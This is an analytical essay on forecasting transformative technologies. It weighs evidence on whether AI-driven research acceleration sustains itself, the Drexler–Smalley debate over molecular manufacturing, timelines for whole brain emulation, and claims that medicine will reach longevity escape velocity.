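Public data support an acceleration in AI capabilities, but not necessarily one caused by research that improves research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method like this can cause a burst of progress that ends once developers have exploited it.

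#### Does the loop sustain itself?

A doubled pace would bring forward forecasts of better AI considerably, since ten years of progress would take five. It would still fall short of an intelligence explosion unless the pace kept rising. Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether it would, by multiplying three quantities:

1. The return to research, which corresponds to r. They assume that the efficiency of AI software and research effort both triple every year, so this is 1.
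2. The amount by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The number of points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They estimate this at 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is greater than 1, so each point on the index has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a 16-point gain between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. That gives about 9% per point and a product of roughly 0.56, well short of 1.

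The result depends heavily on the first quantity, and estimates of it differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the loop would need only 7% per point to sustain itself, less than the 9% they estimate. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was only twofold, their 9% estimate falls to about 4%, and the loop fails under either estimate of the first quantity. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, because better models help researchers more. METR calls the calculation "very loose" and says it can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

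Cunningham and colleagues describe how a real acceleration could still fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, total efficiency would only double. Some parts of the work are also close to a natural limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on the same chip.

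Experiments are another likely bottleneck. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. Smith's article quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and around the clock. That may be right for thinking and coding, but if thousands of these researchers share the same computers, most of them will be waiting for results. They could choose better experiments or find ways to learn from smaller ones, though nobody has yet measured how much this would help.

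Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Smith, Garicano and Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which matches what Bloom and colleagues found elsewhere. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion.

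If the loop sustains itself, it will probably do so first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and note that it need not extend to the rest of the economy. It could bring forward the date of human-level AI but do much less for a technology such as molecular manufacturing, where somebody has to build and test each device.

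## Dating molecular manufacturing and brain emulation from engineering studies

A forecaster can also estimate a date from a design for the finished technology instead of a growth curve. An engineer checks the design against physical law, lists the steps from present methods to the finished product, and estimates how long each step will take.

The check can be rigorous, but the durations are mostly guesses, and Drexler told Gore that he didn't know how to calculate them. He has compared his work with the studies of spaceflight that came before Sputnik. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for a rocket's top speed in 1903, 54 years before the first satellite. The equation was right, but it gave no way to calculate when a satellite would be launched.

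The date also depends on whether researchers work on the steps one after another, in which case the durations add up, or all at once, in which case the slowest step determines the date. A forecaster who overlooks a step will therefore usually predict too early a date.

### Building with positioned molecules

Chemists normally let molecules collide at random in a liquid, and choose ingredients and conditions that favour the reaction they want. In Drexler's positional chemistry, or mechanosynthesis, a machine carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and makes it react there, keeping it away from other spots that may be just as reactive. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, illustrates one such step. A tool pushes a carbon group into a strained double bond on the workpiece, twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds between the group and the tool, then pulls away to break the other.

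*Nanosystems*, which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, calculates how a factory full of such tools would perform. He concludes that, with suitably chosen molecules, a tool could carry out about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Small machines are also very productive for their weight. If an arm is shrunk to a millionth of its length and its tip moves at the same speed, it finishes each movement in a millionth of the time. It handles much smaller parts, but proportionally more arms fit into the same mass. A factory that needs a year to process its own weight would need about half a minute at that scale. The desktop factory that Drexler later described would take hours, which leaves a wide margin for worse performance.

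The ribosome is better evidence for Drexler's general idea than for his design. It shows that a molecular machine can follow instructions and build complicated products reliably. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones agrees that machines can work at this scale, since cells are full of them. But a ribosome works in water, joins a small set of amino acids with one kind of bond, and makes a flexible chain that folds by itself. Drexler's factory would use rigid parts and many kinds of reaction without any liquid, and no living thing contains such a machine.

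### Smalley's objections

Drexler's supporters, including Bostrom, often pointed out that nobody had found a significant error in *Nanosystems*. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since the book. Critics had published objections, and Garfinkel and Drexler debated the technical details in *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), though that was two years before *Nanosystems* appeared. The lack of a refutation is weaker evidence than it seems, because few chemists had a reason to spend months checking a design that nobody was about to build.

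Smalley made the best-known attempt to show that molecular assemblers can't work. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need "magic fingers" to put every atom in its place, as the Foresight Institute quotes him. It would have to control all the atoms around a reaction, and he said there is no room for that many fingers. He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers and couldn't be released.

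Drexler answered Smalley's objection well by pointing out that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley then took up the comparison with enzymes, which he said work only in water. He argued that a machine using them could not make anything unstable in water, or produce silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium, and so could not build a radio or a laser. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would notice a damaged one. Smalley overstated the need for water, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing hardly any. Drexler's main answer was that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control the work, conveyors would bring the parts, and spare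 components would take over from broken ones. Precise positioning would do the job of an enzyme by holding two molecules in the best orientation while they vibrate against each other trillions of times a second.

In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. The atoms have to move along a particular path in many dimensions at once, and a robot arm controls only a few. Drexler had said that if one reaction failed, engineers could choose different molecules, conditions or products. Smalley replied that the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably "very, very short".

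Smalley's most serious objection is his doubt about the number of usable reactions, which neither man could settle by argument. Drexler's calculations apply to suitably chosen molecules, but he does not say in his letters how many suitable ones there are. Engineers could build almost anything from positioned molecules if there are many, but if there are few, a machine might obey every physical law and still make only a few products. Chemists can find out only by testing reactions one at a time, and nobody knows how many tests it would take.

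The National Research Council committee that reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 neither endorsed nor rejected it. The committee had doubts about error rates and speed, and it found that nobody could reliably predict which research paths would lead to such systems. Anyone who puts dates on the steps has to assume that the committee was wrong about this. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to laboratory demonstrations.

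### The steps and the missing programme

Drexler's letters describe a path in which researchers would first use self-assembly to make molecular machines that work in solution. These machines would give them some control over where reactions happen, which they would use to build better machines. In 2007 the Foresight Institute and the research organisation Battelle published a longer roadmap, *Productive Nanosystems*. It describes some routes that start with scanning-probe microscopes and others that start with self-assembling molecules such as DNA and proteins.

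Drexler also wrote that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not reach the goal, which would need one coordinated effort to design parts that work together. Bostrom noted that the American government spent more than $600 million on its nanotechnology programme in 2002, but only a small part went to work relevant to assemblers. The early dates therefore assumed a programme that nobody was funding. If the forecasts were conditional on funding, as a supporter can fairly say, they depended on a political decision that could not be predicted from the physics of assemblers.

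Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected molecular assembly to provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. By the end of 2026, researchers had built several of the early pieces:

- In 2012 a group led by the physicist Michelle Simmons used a scanning-probe microscope to position a single phosphorus atom in a silicon crystal, where it worked as a transistor.
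- Chemists fold DNA into planned shapes and have made DNA machines that walk along a track and sort molecular cargo.
- In 2013 a group led by the chemist David Leigh made an artificial machine that moves along a molecular strand and joins the amino acids it meets. It joined three of them, and each bond took hours.
- Biochemists can design proteins that do not exist in nature. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, which Drexler had proposed as a first step in 1981.

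The designed proteins are progress along Drexler's path, but all these devices are still very far from a factory. Leigh's machine works billions of times more slowly than the tools in *Nanosystems*. A microscope that placed one carbon atom a second would need more than a quadrillion years to build a single gram. Even at a million atoms a second it would take over a billion years, so a desktop factory would need trillions of arms working in parallel. Nobody has built one such general-purpose arm, let alone a machine that could make the others. The insiders' guess was 2018, give or take a decade, a range that runs until 2028.

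### The roadmap for emulating a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, applied the same approach to uploading after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They tried to follow the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who designs a technology on paper should also list its untested assumptions and the experiments that could prove them wrong. This makes their study easier to check than most forecasts in the field.

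*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match what a system does, but an emulation has to do it through the same internal processes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would contain the memory or report that it was gone. A chatbot that sounds like a particular person therefore does not fulfil a forecast of uploading.

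The roadmap divides the work into three parts:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Participants at the workshop thought the images would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
2. **Interpretation.** Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, identifies the types of cell and estimates how each one behaves.
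3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the resulting model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that to emulate a brain, researchers need to know only its parts and the rules by which they affect each other, not how the whole brain produces thought. If they are right, Allen's complexity brake matters less for emulation than for an AI designed from an understanding of cognition. But researchers would still have to understand the parts very well.

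How well a brain can be emulated depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An emulator of an old computer tracks its bits and ignores its electric currents, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. A turbulent fluid has no level at which the smaller details can be ignored in this way, because small eddies affect large ones. If the brain resembles the computer, a model can leave out everything below a certain scale, but if it resembles the fluid, emulation may be impossible in practice.

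Nobody knows which level is sufficient, so the roadmap estimates the computing power needed for each. The dates are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy that much. One column extrapolates from supercomputers, where the computing power a dollar buys grew tenfold every 3.7 years, and the other from ordinary computers, where the same growth took 6.4 years.

| What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
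|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| The same, with the chemicals in each section | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| The same, with proteins and active genes | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
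| Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose a level of detail between individual neurons and chemicals. That narrower range still gives dates from 2019 to 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating the brain at the electrical level is enough. On the slower trend, this holds only for a project that spends a billion dollars, which moves the date from 2068 to 2049.

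The computing power a dollar buys has since grown at a rate between the two trends, closer to the slower one. At the launch price, $1 million of RTX 5080 graphics cards performs roughly 6 × 10^16 32-bit operations per second. For January 2025, the slower trend implies about 2 × 10^15 and the faster one about 4 × 10^19.

The table gives dates only for the hardware, and hardware has not been the main obstacle so far. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main constraints to be computing power and funding for scanning. They thought existing computers could already simulate a honeybee's brain in fairly coarse detail, and saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. Eighteen years later, nobody has produced a verified emulation of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists published their wiring in 1986.

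### Sandberg's distribution of dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include the other obstacles. A Monte Carlo model draws every uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures from these inputs:

- The necessary level of detail is probably near the electrical one, with a standard deviation of one level.
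- The project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing.
- The price of computing follows an S-curve fitted to past data, so it eventually stops falling.
- Serious work on scanning starts at some point within 30 years, and typically takes about ten years from then.
- The neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

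Emulation arrives when the last of its three requirements (hardware, scanning and neuroscience) is ready, so a forecast based on all three tends to give a later date than any one of them alone would give. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three were ready by then would be 12.5%.

Sandberg ran the model with two sets of data on past computer prices. The table shows how much the choice matters.

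| Result | Data from Koh and Magee (2006) | Data from Nordhaus (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Chance that computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Hardware is the last requirement to arrive | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience is the last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning is the last | 8% | 17% |

The median applies only to futures in which emulation succeeds. With the first set of data, the chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40% when futures in which it fails are included. The second set gives an earlier median but a chance of only about 25% by that date. The second set therefore looks more optimistic if only the medians are quoted, although it makes emulation less likely.

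In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Robin Hanson objected that Sandberg's S-curve has computing costs stop falling by about 2040, relative to what anyone would spend on such a project. Sandberg later added a version in which prices keep falling exponentially, and agreed that physical limits need not set a lowest price, since a rich enough civilisation could afford vast resources. But his model may be too optimistic in ignoring the cost of electricity, because some of its futures need more power for one brain than the whole world now generates.

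The neuroscience estimate is the weakest part of the model. Sandberg doubts that anybody can predict how long such an open-ended problem will take, because researchers will only learn which past projects it resembles after they have solved much of it. He also assumes that a solution exists. He fairly describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. The model is still useful, because readers can replace any guess they disagree with and see how the date changes.

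Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, judged that emulation would most likely succeed by 2063. They compared four scenarios, which differed in whether engineers develop tiny probes to record from living brains and whether the people involved cooperate. Their date is close to Sandberg's median, but it is not an independent measurement, because they reached it by choosing the most likely of the four scenarios.

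### From fly to mouse to human

Scanning has advanced a great deal since the roadmap. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* reports that in October 2024 scientists at 127 institutions published the complete connectome, or wiring diagram, of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another large collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

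| Animal | Neurons | Compared with the fly | Brain volume compared with the fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 times | About 10,000 times |
| Human | 86 billion | About 600,000 times | About 30 million times |

Between the mapping of the worm's nervous system in 1986 and the fly's brain in 2024, the number of neurons mapped in a single animal rose 460-fold, doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, researchers would finish mapping a mouse brain in the early 2060s and a human brain in about 2106. Two animals are very weak evidence of a trend, and progress looks faster by volume, since the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex already mapped is 25 times the size of a fly's brain. But it is only about a four-hundredth of the mouse's brain and less than a millionth of a human one.

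Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm connectome and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are harder to trace because they are larger and more complicated. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. It has halved about every five years since 1986, and at that pace it would reach one cent in the 2090s. That could happen much sooner if software takes over checking the traced neurons. Recent AI methods have already cut some important error rates at least tenfold.

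A wiring diagram is also not enough to run a brain. The memo *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* compares it to the weights of an artificial neural network, which are usable only if one also knows how each unit computes. Electron microscopes show where the synapses are but reveal little about the molecules that determine their effect. Recording neurons at work could supply the missing information, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of the individual neurons in any animal's nervous system at once. Researchers have reached about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of the worm. In mice they can record about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep recordings of whole mammalian brains out of reach for the foreseeable future.

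Researchers will therefore have to infer how a human neuron behaves from its structure. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this in 2008 as one of the main uncertainties, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call it unsolved. Zanichelli's group proposes to learn how structure relates to behaviour in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that the same relationship holds in humans.

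Envisioning's *Neither Artificial Nor Intelligent (132)* reports that in 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 125,000 fruit fly neurons to a simulated body, which then produced several natural-looking behaviours. According to the newsletter, this is apparently the first whole-brain emulation to do so. The result is impressive if the behaviour really comes from the fly's wiring, but the claim is the company's own. Asterisk proposes a harder test for worms that would also suit flies. The model should react as the real animal does when poked or exposed to light, and its behaviour should not drift away from the animal's over time.

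*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) considers it possible that emulations of animal brains with fewer than a million neurons will pass such a test within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The field has fewer than 500 dedicated researchers, so one large grant could shift the date considerably. A successful fly emulation would show that scale separation exists in at least one brain, and would make a date for mouse emulation much less speculative. A date for human emulation currently depends on steps that nobody has completed in any animal.

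### Do several routes make success likelier?

How much Bostrom's several routes improve the chance of success depends on how large an obstacle they share. Suppose researchers have a chance *s* of overcoming an obstacle that all the routes share, and each of *n* routes then has an independent chance *p* of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is

s × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

In each row of the table, a single route has a 30% chance of success.

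| Chance of overcoming the shared obstacle | Chance of each route after that | Three routes | Ten routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 50% | 60% | 47% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Adding routes makes success almost certain if they share no obstacle, but if they share a substantial one, even a hundred routes cannot raise the chance above *s*. The shared obstacle also limits how early success can come, since no route can finish before researchers overcome it.

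Bostrom's three routes to an assembler differ most in their early steps, where researchers have already made progress on each. All three later need a large set of reactions that a machine can carry out reliably, which is where Smalley expected failure. The routes also compete for the same limited funding. Having three routes therefore makes success in the early steps more likely, but it does little to raise the chance of achieving the reliable reactions that Smalley doubted.

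There are several separate ways to scan a brain for emulation. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it keeps molecular labels that electron microscopy doesn't capture. X-ray microscopes can image much thicker pieces. If one method proves too slow, another may work, but with all of them researchers would still have to infer behaviour from structure. Bostrom's alternative of disassembling a brain atom by atom would have to wait for molecular nanotechnology.

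The argument has worked better for superintelligence. AI has advanced rapidly through large trained networks, even though uploading, another route Bostrom listed, remains far away.

### Would advanced AI bring the dates forward?

AI has already sped up work on brain emulation and molecular manufacturing by tracing neurons through electron-microscope images and designing proteins that fold into a chosen shape. A much more capable AI could speed up other work in these fields that consists mainly of calculation and interpretation.

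How much AI would speed up emulation depends on which requirement is met last. Hardware came last in 56% of Sandberg's main set of successful futures. In those, an AI that solved all of neuroscience overnight would not change the date unless it also made computers cheaper. Neuroscience came last in another 35%, where the same AI would bring the date forward until the next requirement became the bottleneck. Recent evidence favours the second case. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse's brain needs about 10^14 operations per second, which a single modern AI chip can provide, though the model needs several times the chip's memory. The main shortage is data, and an AI would still need somebody to run the experiments that supply it.

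AI might also weaken the motive for working on brain emulation. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons says he first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer by giving it something closer to human values. He is now less sure of that reason because AI is developing so fast. He still sees other uses for emulations, but losing one of the main arguments for funding would hurt a field of only 500 people.

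Molecular manufacturing might gain more from AI, because much of the unfinished work is design. A program could search millions of possible reactions for ones that a positioned tool could carry out, which Smalley thought would be few. Chemists would then have to try the best candidates on a real surface and count the errors. The search might take days, but no existing machine could test the candidates nearly as fast.

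## The forecast that medicine will outpace ageing

Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey expect many people alive today to escape death from old age, even though medicine won't have a complete cure for ageing in time. De Grey argued in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that each therapy only has to keep people healthy until a better one arrives. If the first rejuvenation therapies extended healthy life by 30%, they would give their first users about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop therapies that add another 30%.

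A few years' difference in age could then greatly affect how long someone lives. People who are already frail when the first therapies arrive would probably outlive their parents by only 20 to 30 years, while slightly younger people would never become frail. De Grey calculated that if death rates at all ages fell by 10% every year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

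The later therapies have to be better because the first ones would leave some damage behind. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), de Grey imagines 60-year-olds with 60 years' worth each of "easy" damage, which the first therapies can remove, and "difficult" damage, which they can't. Treatment makes these people biologically 40. At about 80 they are biologically 60 again, but with 20 years' worth of easy damage and 80 of difficult damage, so the same therapy might take only ten years off their biological age. If nobody improved it, each treatment would help less than the last, and they would soon die of old age.

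De Grey thinks researchers could keep ahead of ageing in humans but not in mice. If a therapy trebled the remaining life of a mouse with one year to live, researchers would have two years to find a better therapy before the mouse again had one year to live. For a 60-year-old human, they would have about 20 years.

De Grey's evidence that better therapies would arrive in time comes from the history of technology. People tried and failed for centuries to build a controllable flying machine, but Lindbergh flew the Atlantic 24 years after the first powered flight, jet airliners followed 22 years later, and Concorde 20 years after that. De Grey infers that breakthroughs are hard to date while later improvements come at a fairly steady pace. But no faster airliner ever replaced Concorde, so steady improvement can stop.

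### Repairing the damage

De Grey calls his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). Metabolism constantly damages the body as a side effect, but people function well until middle age, so the body evidently tolerates some damage. Researchers don't understand metabolism well enough to change it safely, so de Grey would leave it alone and periodically remove the damage. *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (de Grey, 2006) lists seven kinds of damage.

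| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Lost or shrunken cells | Stem cells, growth factors and exercise |
| Worn-out cells that harm their surroundings | Killing these cells |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Removing every cell's ability to lengthen its telomeres (the ends of its chromosomes), which tumours need to keep growing |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Making 13 mitochondrial proteins from genes placed in the cell's nucleus |
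| Waste inside cells | Enzymes from microbes that can digest it |
| Waste between cells | Getting the immune system to clear it |
| Cross-links that stiffen tissue | Molecules that break them |

De Grey estimates that halving all seven kinds of damage would give middle-aged people about 30 more healthy years. In a 2005 lecture, he gave a 50% chance that the first versions of all these therapies would exist within about 25 years, if the laboratory work got good funding soon. If the seven projects succeed or fail independently, each needs a 91% chance of success (0.91⁷ is about 0.5), which is very optimistic for a list that includes changing the telomeres of the whole body.

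In *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns*, Phoenix and de Grey (2007) simulated the build-up of damage to find out how quickly the therapies would have to improve. Their model closely reproduces the ages at which people die in well-protected populations. When they added repair therapies, they found that a plausible rate of progress could extend life indefinitely once the therapies were effective enough. According to de Grey, the share of damage that therapies can't repair has to halve about every 40 years at first, and more slowly after that.

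A much simpler calculation gives almost the same figure. Suppose damage builds up evenly over a lifetime. At 60, another year adds one-sixtieth to the total, so to keep the amount of irreparable damage constant, the irreparable share has to shrink by one-sixtieth a year, or halve every 42 years. At 100, another year adds only one-hundredth, so the share has to halve only every 69 years.

The required pace is therefore modest, but it applies only once the first therapies exist. The model can't show when that will happen. It matches real death rates well, but that doesn't show that repair would work in a living body.

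### How the dates have moved

In 2004, de Grey thought effective human therapies would probably take at least 25 years and could take 100. In a 2005 lecture, he put the even-odds date at about 2030, and in a scenario he published in 2007, human rejuvenation arrives in 2031. According to SENS Research Foundation's *Defeating Aging by 2036*, he later gave a 50% chance that medicine could control ageing by 2036. In a more recent interview with The Good Men Project, he expected escape velocity in the second half of the 2030s, with at least a 10% chance that unforeseen obstacles would delay it by a century.

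These dates concern slightly different achievements, but de Grey's even-odds date moved about six years later between 2005 and 2021. Over those 16 years, the predicted wait fell from 25 years to 15.

De Grey's forecast for mice has done worse. In 2004 he thought it highly probable that within ten years, given about $100 million a year, researchers would triple the remaining lifespan of mice that were already two-thirds of the way through a normal life. Nobody has reported achieving this. As with molecular manufacturing, de Grey can say that the money never came, but he expected this result to convince the public that human therapies were worth paying for.

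In 2009, Kurzweil claimed that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of 40 by 2024 (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025), but it could not do so by then. He says that research already gives people back about four months for every year they live, and that it will give back a full year by 2029 (Channel 24, Ukraine, *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше*, 2026). In an interview quoted in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026), he gives 2032 as the date for the full year. Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026) reports that scientists are intrigued but far from convinced.

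### A year of life every year

In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that the world's highest national life expectancy had risen in a straight line since 1840, by about 2.5 years per decade. Escape velocity needs about four times that rate, so that life expectancy rises by a year for every year that passes.

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, which is a rise of about 9% a year. To keep the risk from rising, medicine would have to lower the death rate at every adult age by 8.3% a year. (De Grey uses 10%, the difference in death rates between one age and the next at the ages when most people die.) A 61-year-old would then face the risk that a 60-year-old faced the year before, and life expectancy would rise by about a year each year. If life expectancy rises by only a quarter of a year each year, death rates are falling by just 2.1% a year.

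The straight-line rise in life expectancy therefore already reflects exponential progress against death. When death rates fall by the same percentage every year, life expectancy rises by the same amount every year. For the yearly gain to grow exponentially, death rates would have to fall by a larger percentage each year. If life expectancy now rises by four months a year, the gain would have to double about every four years to reach twelve months by 2032. That would fit Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but the record since 1840 shows no such acceleration.

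Oeppen and Vaupel's figure also overstates how much older people have gained, because it measures life expectancy at birth. Saving a child from an infection adds decades to that child's life but does nothing for a 60-year-old. American life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, according to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*. That is an average gain of 0.27 years per calendar year. Over the same period, remaining life expectancy at 65 rose from about 12 years to 19, an average gain of less than 0.07 years per calendar year.

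In the official US life table that Channel 24 cites, a man of 60 can expect to live another 21.79 years and a man of 61 another 21.04. The difference is only three-quarters of a year because the man of 61 has survived a year in which some others died. To keep his remaining time from shrinking, medicine would still have to add three-quarters of a year every year, more than ten times the average yearly gain it achieved for 65-year-olds over the twentieth century.

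Curing single diseases falls far short of outpacing ageing. If a disease causes a quarter of deaths at every adult age, curing it lowers adult death rates by a quarter. Because those rates double about every 8 years of age, the cure gives adults the death rate of people 8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.75), or 3.3, years younger.

| Share of adult deaths prevented | Years of life gained |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 3.3 |
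| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |

The gain is small because someone saved from cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's heart, blood vessels and brain. Reaching escape velocity this way would require preventing a quarter of the remaining deaths about every three years. Later cures would add more than the first ones because fewer diseases would remain to kill the survivors. But the survivors would also reach ages at which new problems appear, as de Grey expects. The calculation supports his view that medicine must treat ageing itself.

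### Evidence that the gains are slowing

S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, has long thought that life expectancy would level off. As he recalls in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, he and his colleagues estimated in 1990 that this would happen at around 85 years (88 for women and 82 for men).

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, Olshansky and colleagues tested the forecast against deaths from 1990 to 2019 in eight countries with very long-lived populations, Hong Kong and the United States. Channel 24 reports that life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years, or 0.22 years per year, but that the gains mostly slowed. Each additional year of life expectancy required a larger reduction in death rates than the one before. Olshansky and colleagues concluded that radical life extension was implausible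 this century unless researchers could markedly slow ageing itself.

Olshansky also has a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who said in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had probably been born already. Each put $150 into a fund to be paid to the winner's heirs in 2150, and they later doubled the stakes. Austad could win without escape velocity, since he needs only one exceptional person, but if medicine reached it in the 2030s, someone would almost certainly turn 150 by 2150.

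Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied people born in 23 rich countries between 1939 and 2000. The usual life expectancy figure combines the death rates of all ages in a single year. Andrade and colleagues instead estimated how long people born in a given year will live on average, using six methods to forecast the remaining deaths. In the leading country, this average rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born later, the six methods forecast a rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years. If the earlier trend had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but the forecasts put the average below 100 for every birth year through 2000.

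The forecasting methods may be somewhat too pessimistic. When Andrade and colleagues tested five of them on people born from 1919 to 1938, the methods' errors equalled 13% to 79% of the forecast shortfall, depending on which was used. Such errors could explain part of the slowdown, but probably not all of it. The average yearly gains for Switzerland, often the leading country, show where the slowdown comes from.

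| Age at which death rates fell | Gain, born 1900–1938 | Gain, born 1939–2000 | The same if future death rates fall twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, whose death rates are already so low that little is left to gain. This part of the slowdown has already happened, so it doesn't depend on the forecasts. But escape velocity depends on gains among people over 60, which have hardly slowed, so the study is weaker evidence against it than the headline result suggests. Falling death rates after 60 added only about a tenth of a year even when progress was fast, and this counts more against de Grey and Kurzweil than the slowdown does.

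Supporters of life extension reply that past gains are a poor guide to what a new kind of medicine could achieve. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that those gains came from treating the symptoms of ageing, and that an industry aimed at its causes should do much better. Andrade and colleagues also accept that medical breakthroughs could prove their forecasts wrong. Their most optimistic case in the table doubles the rate at which death rates fall, but escape velocity needs about four times the record pace.

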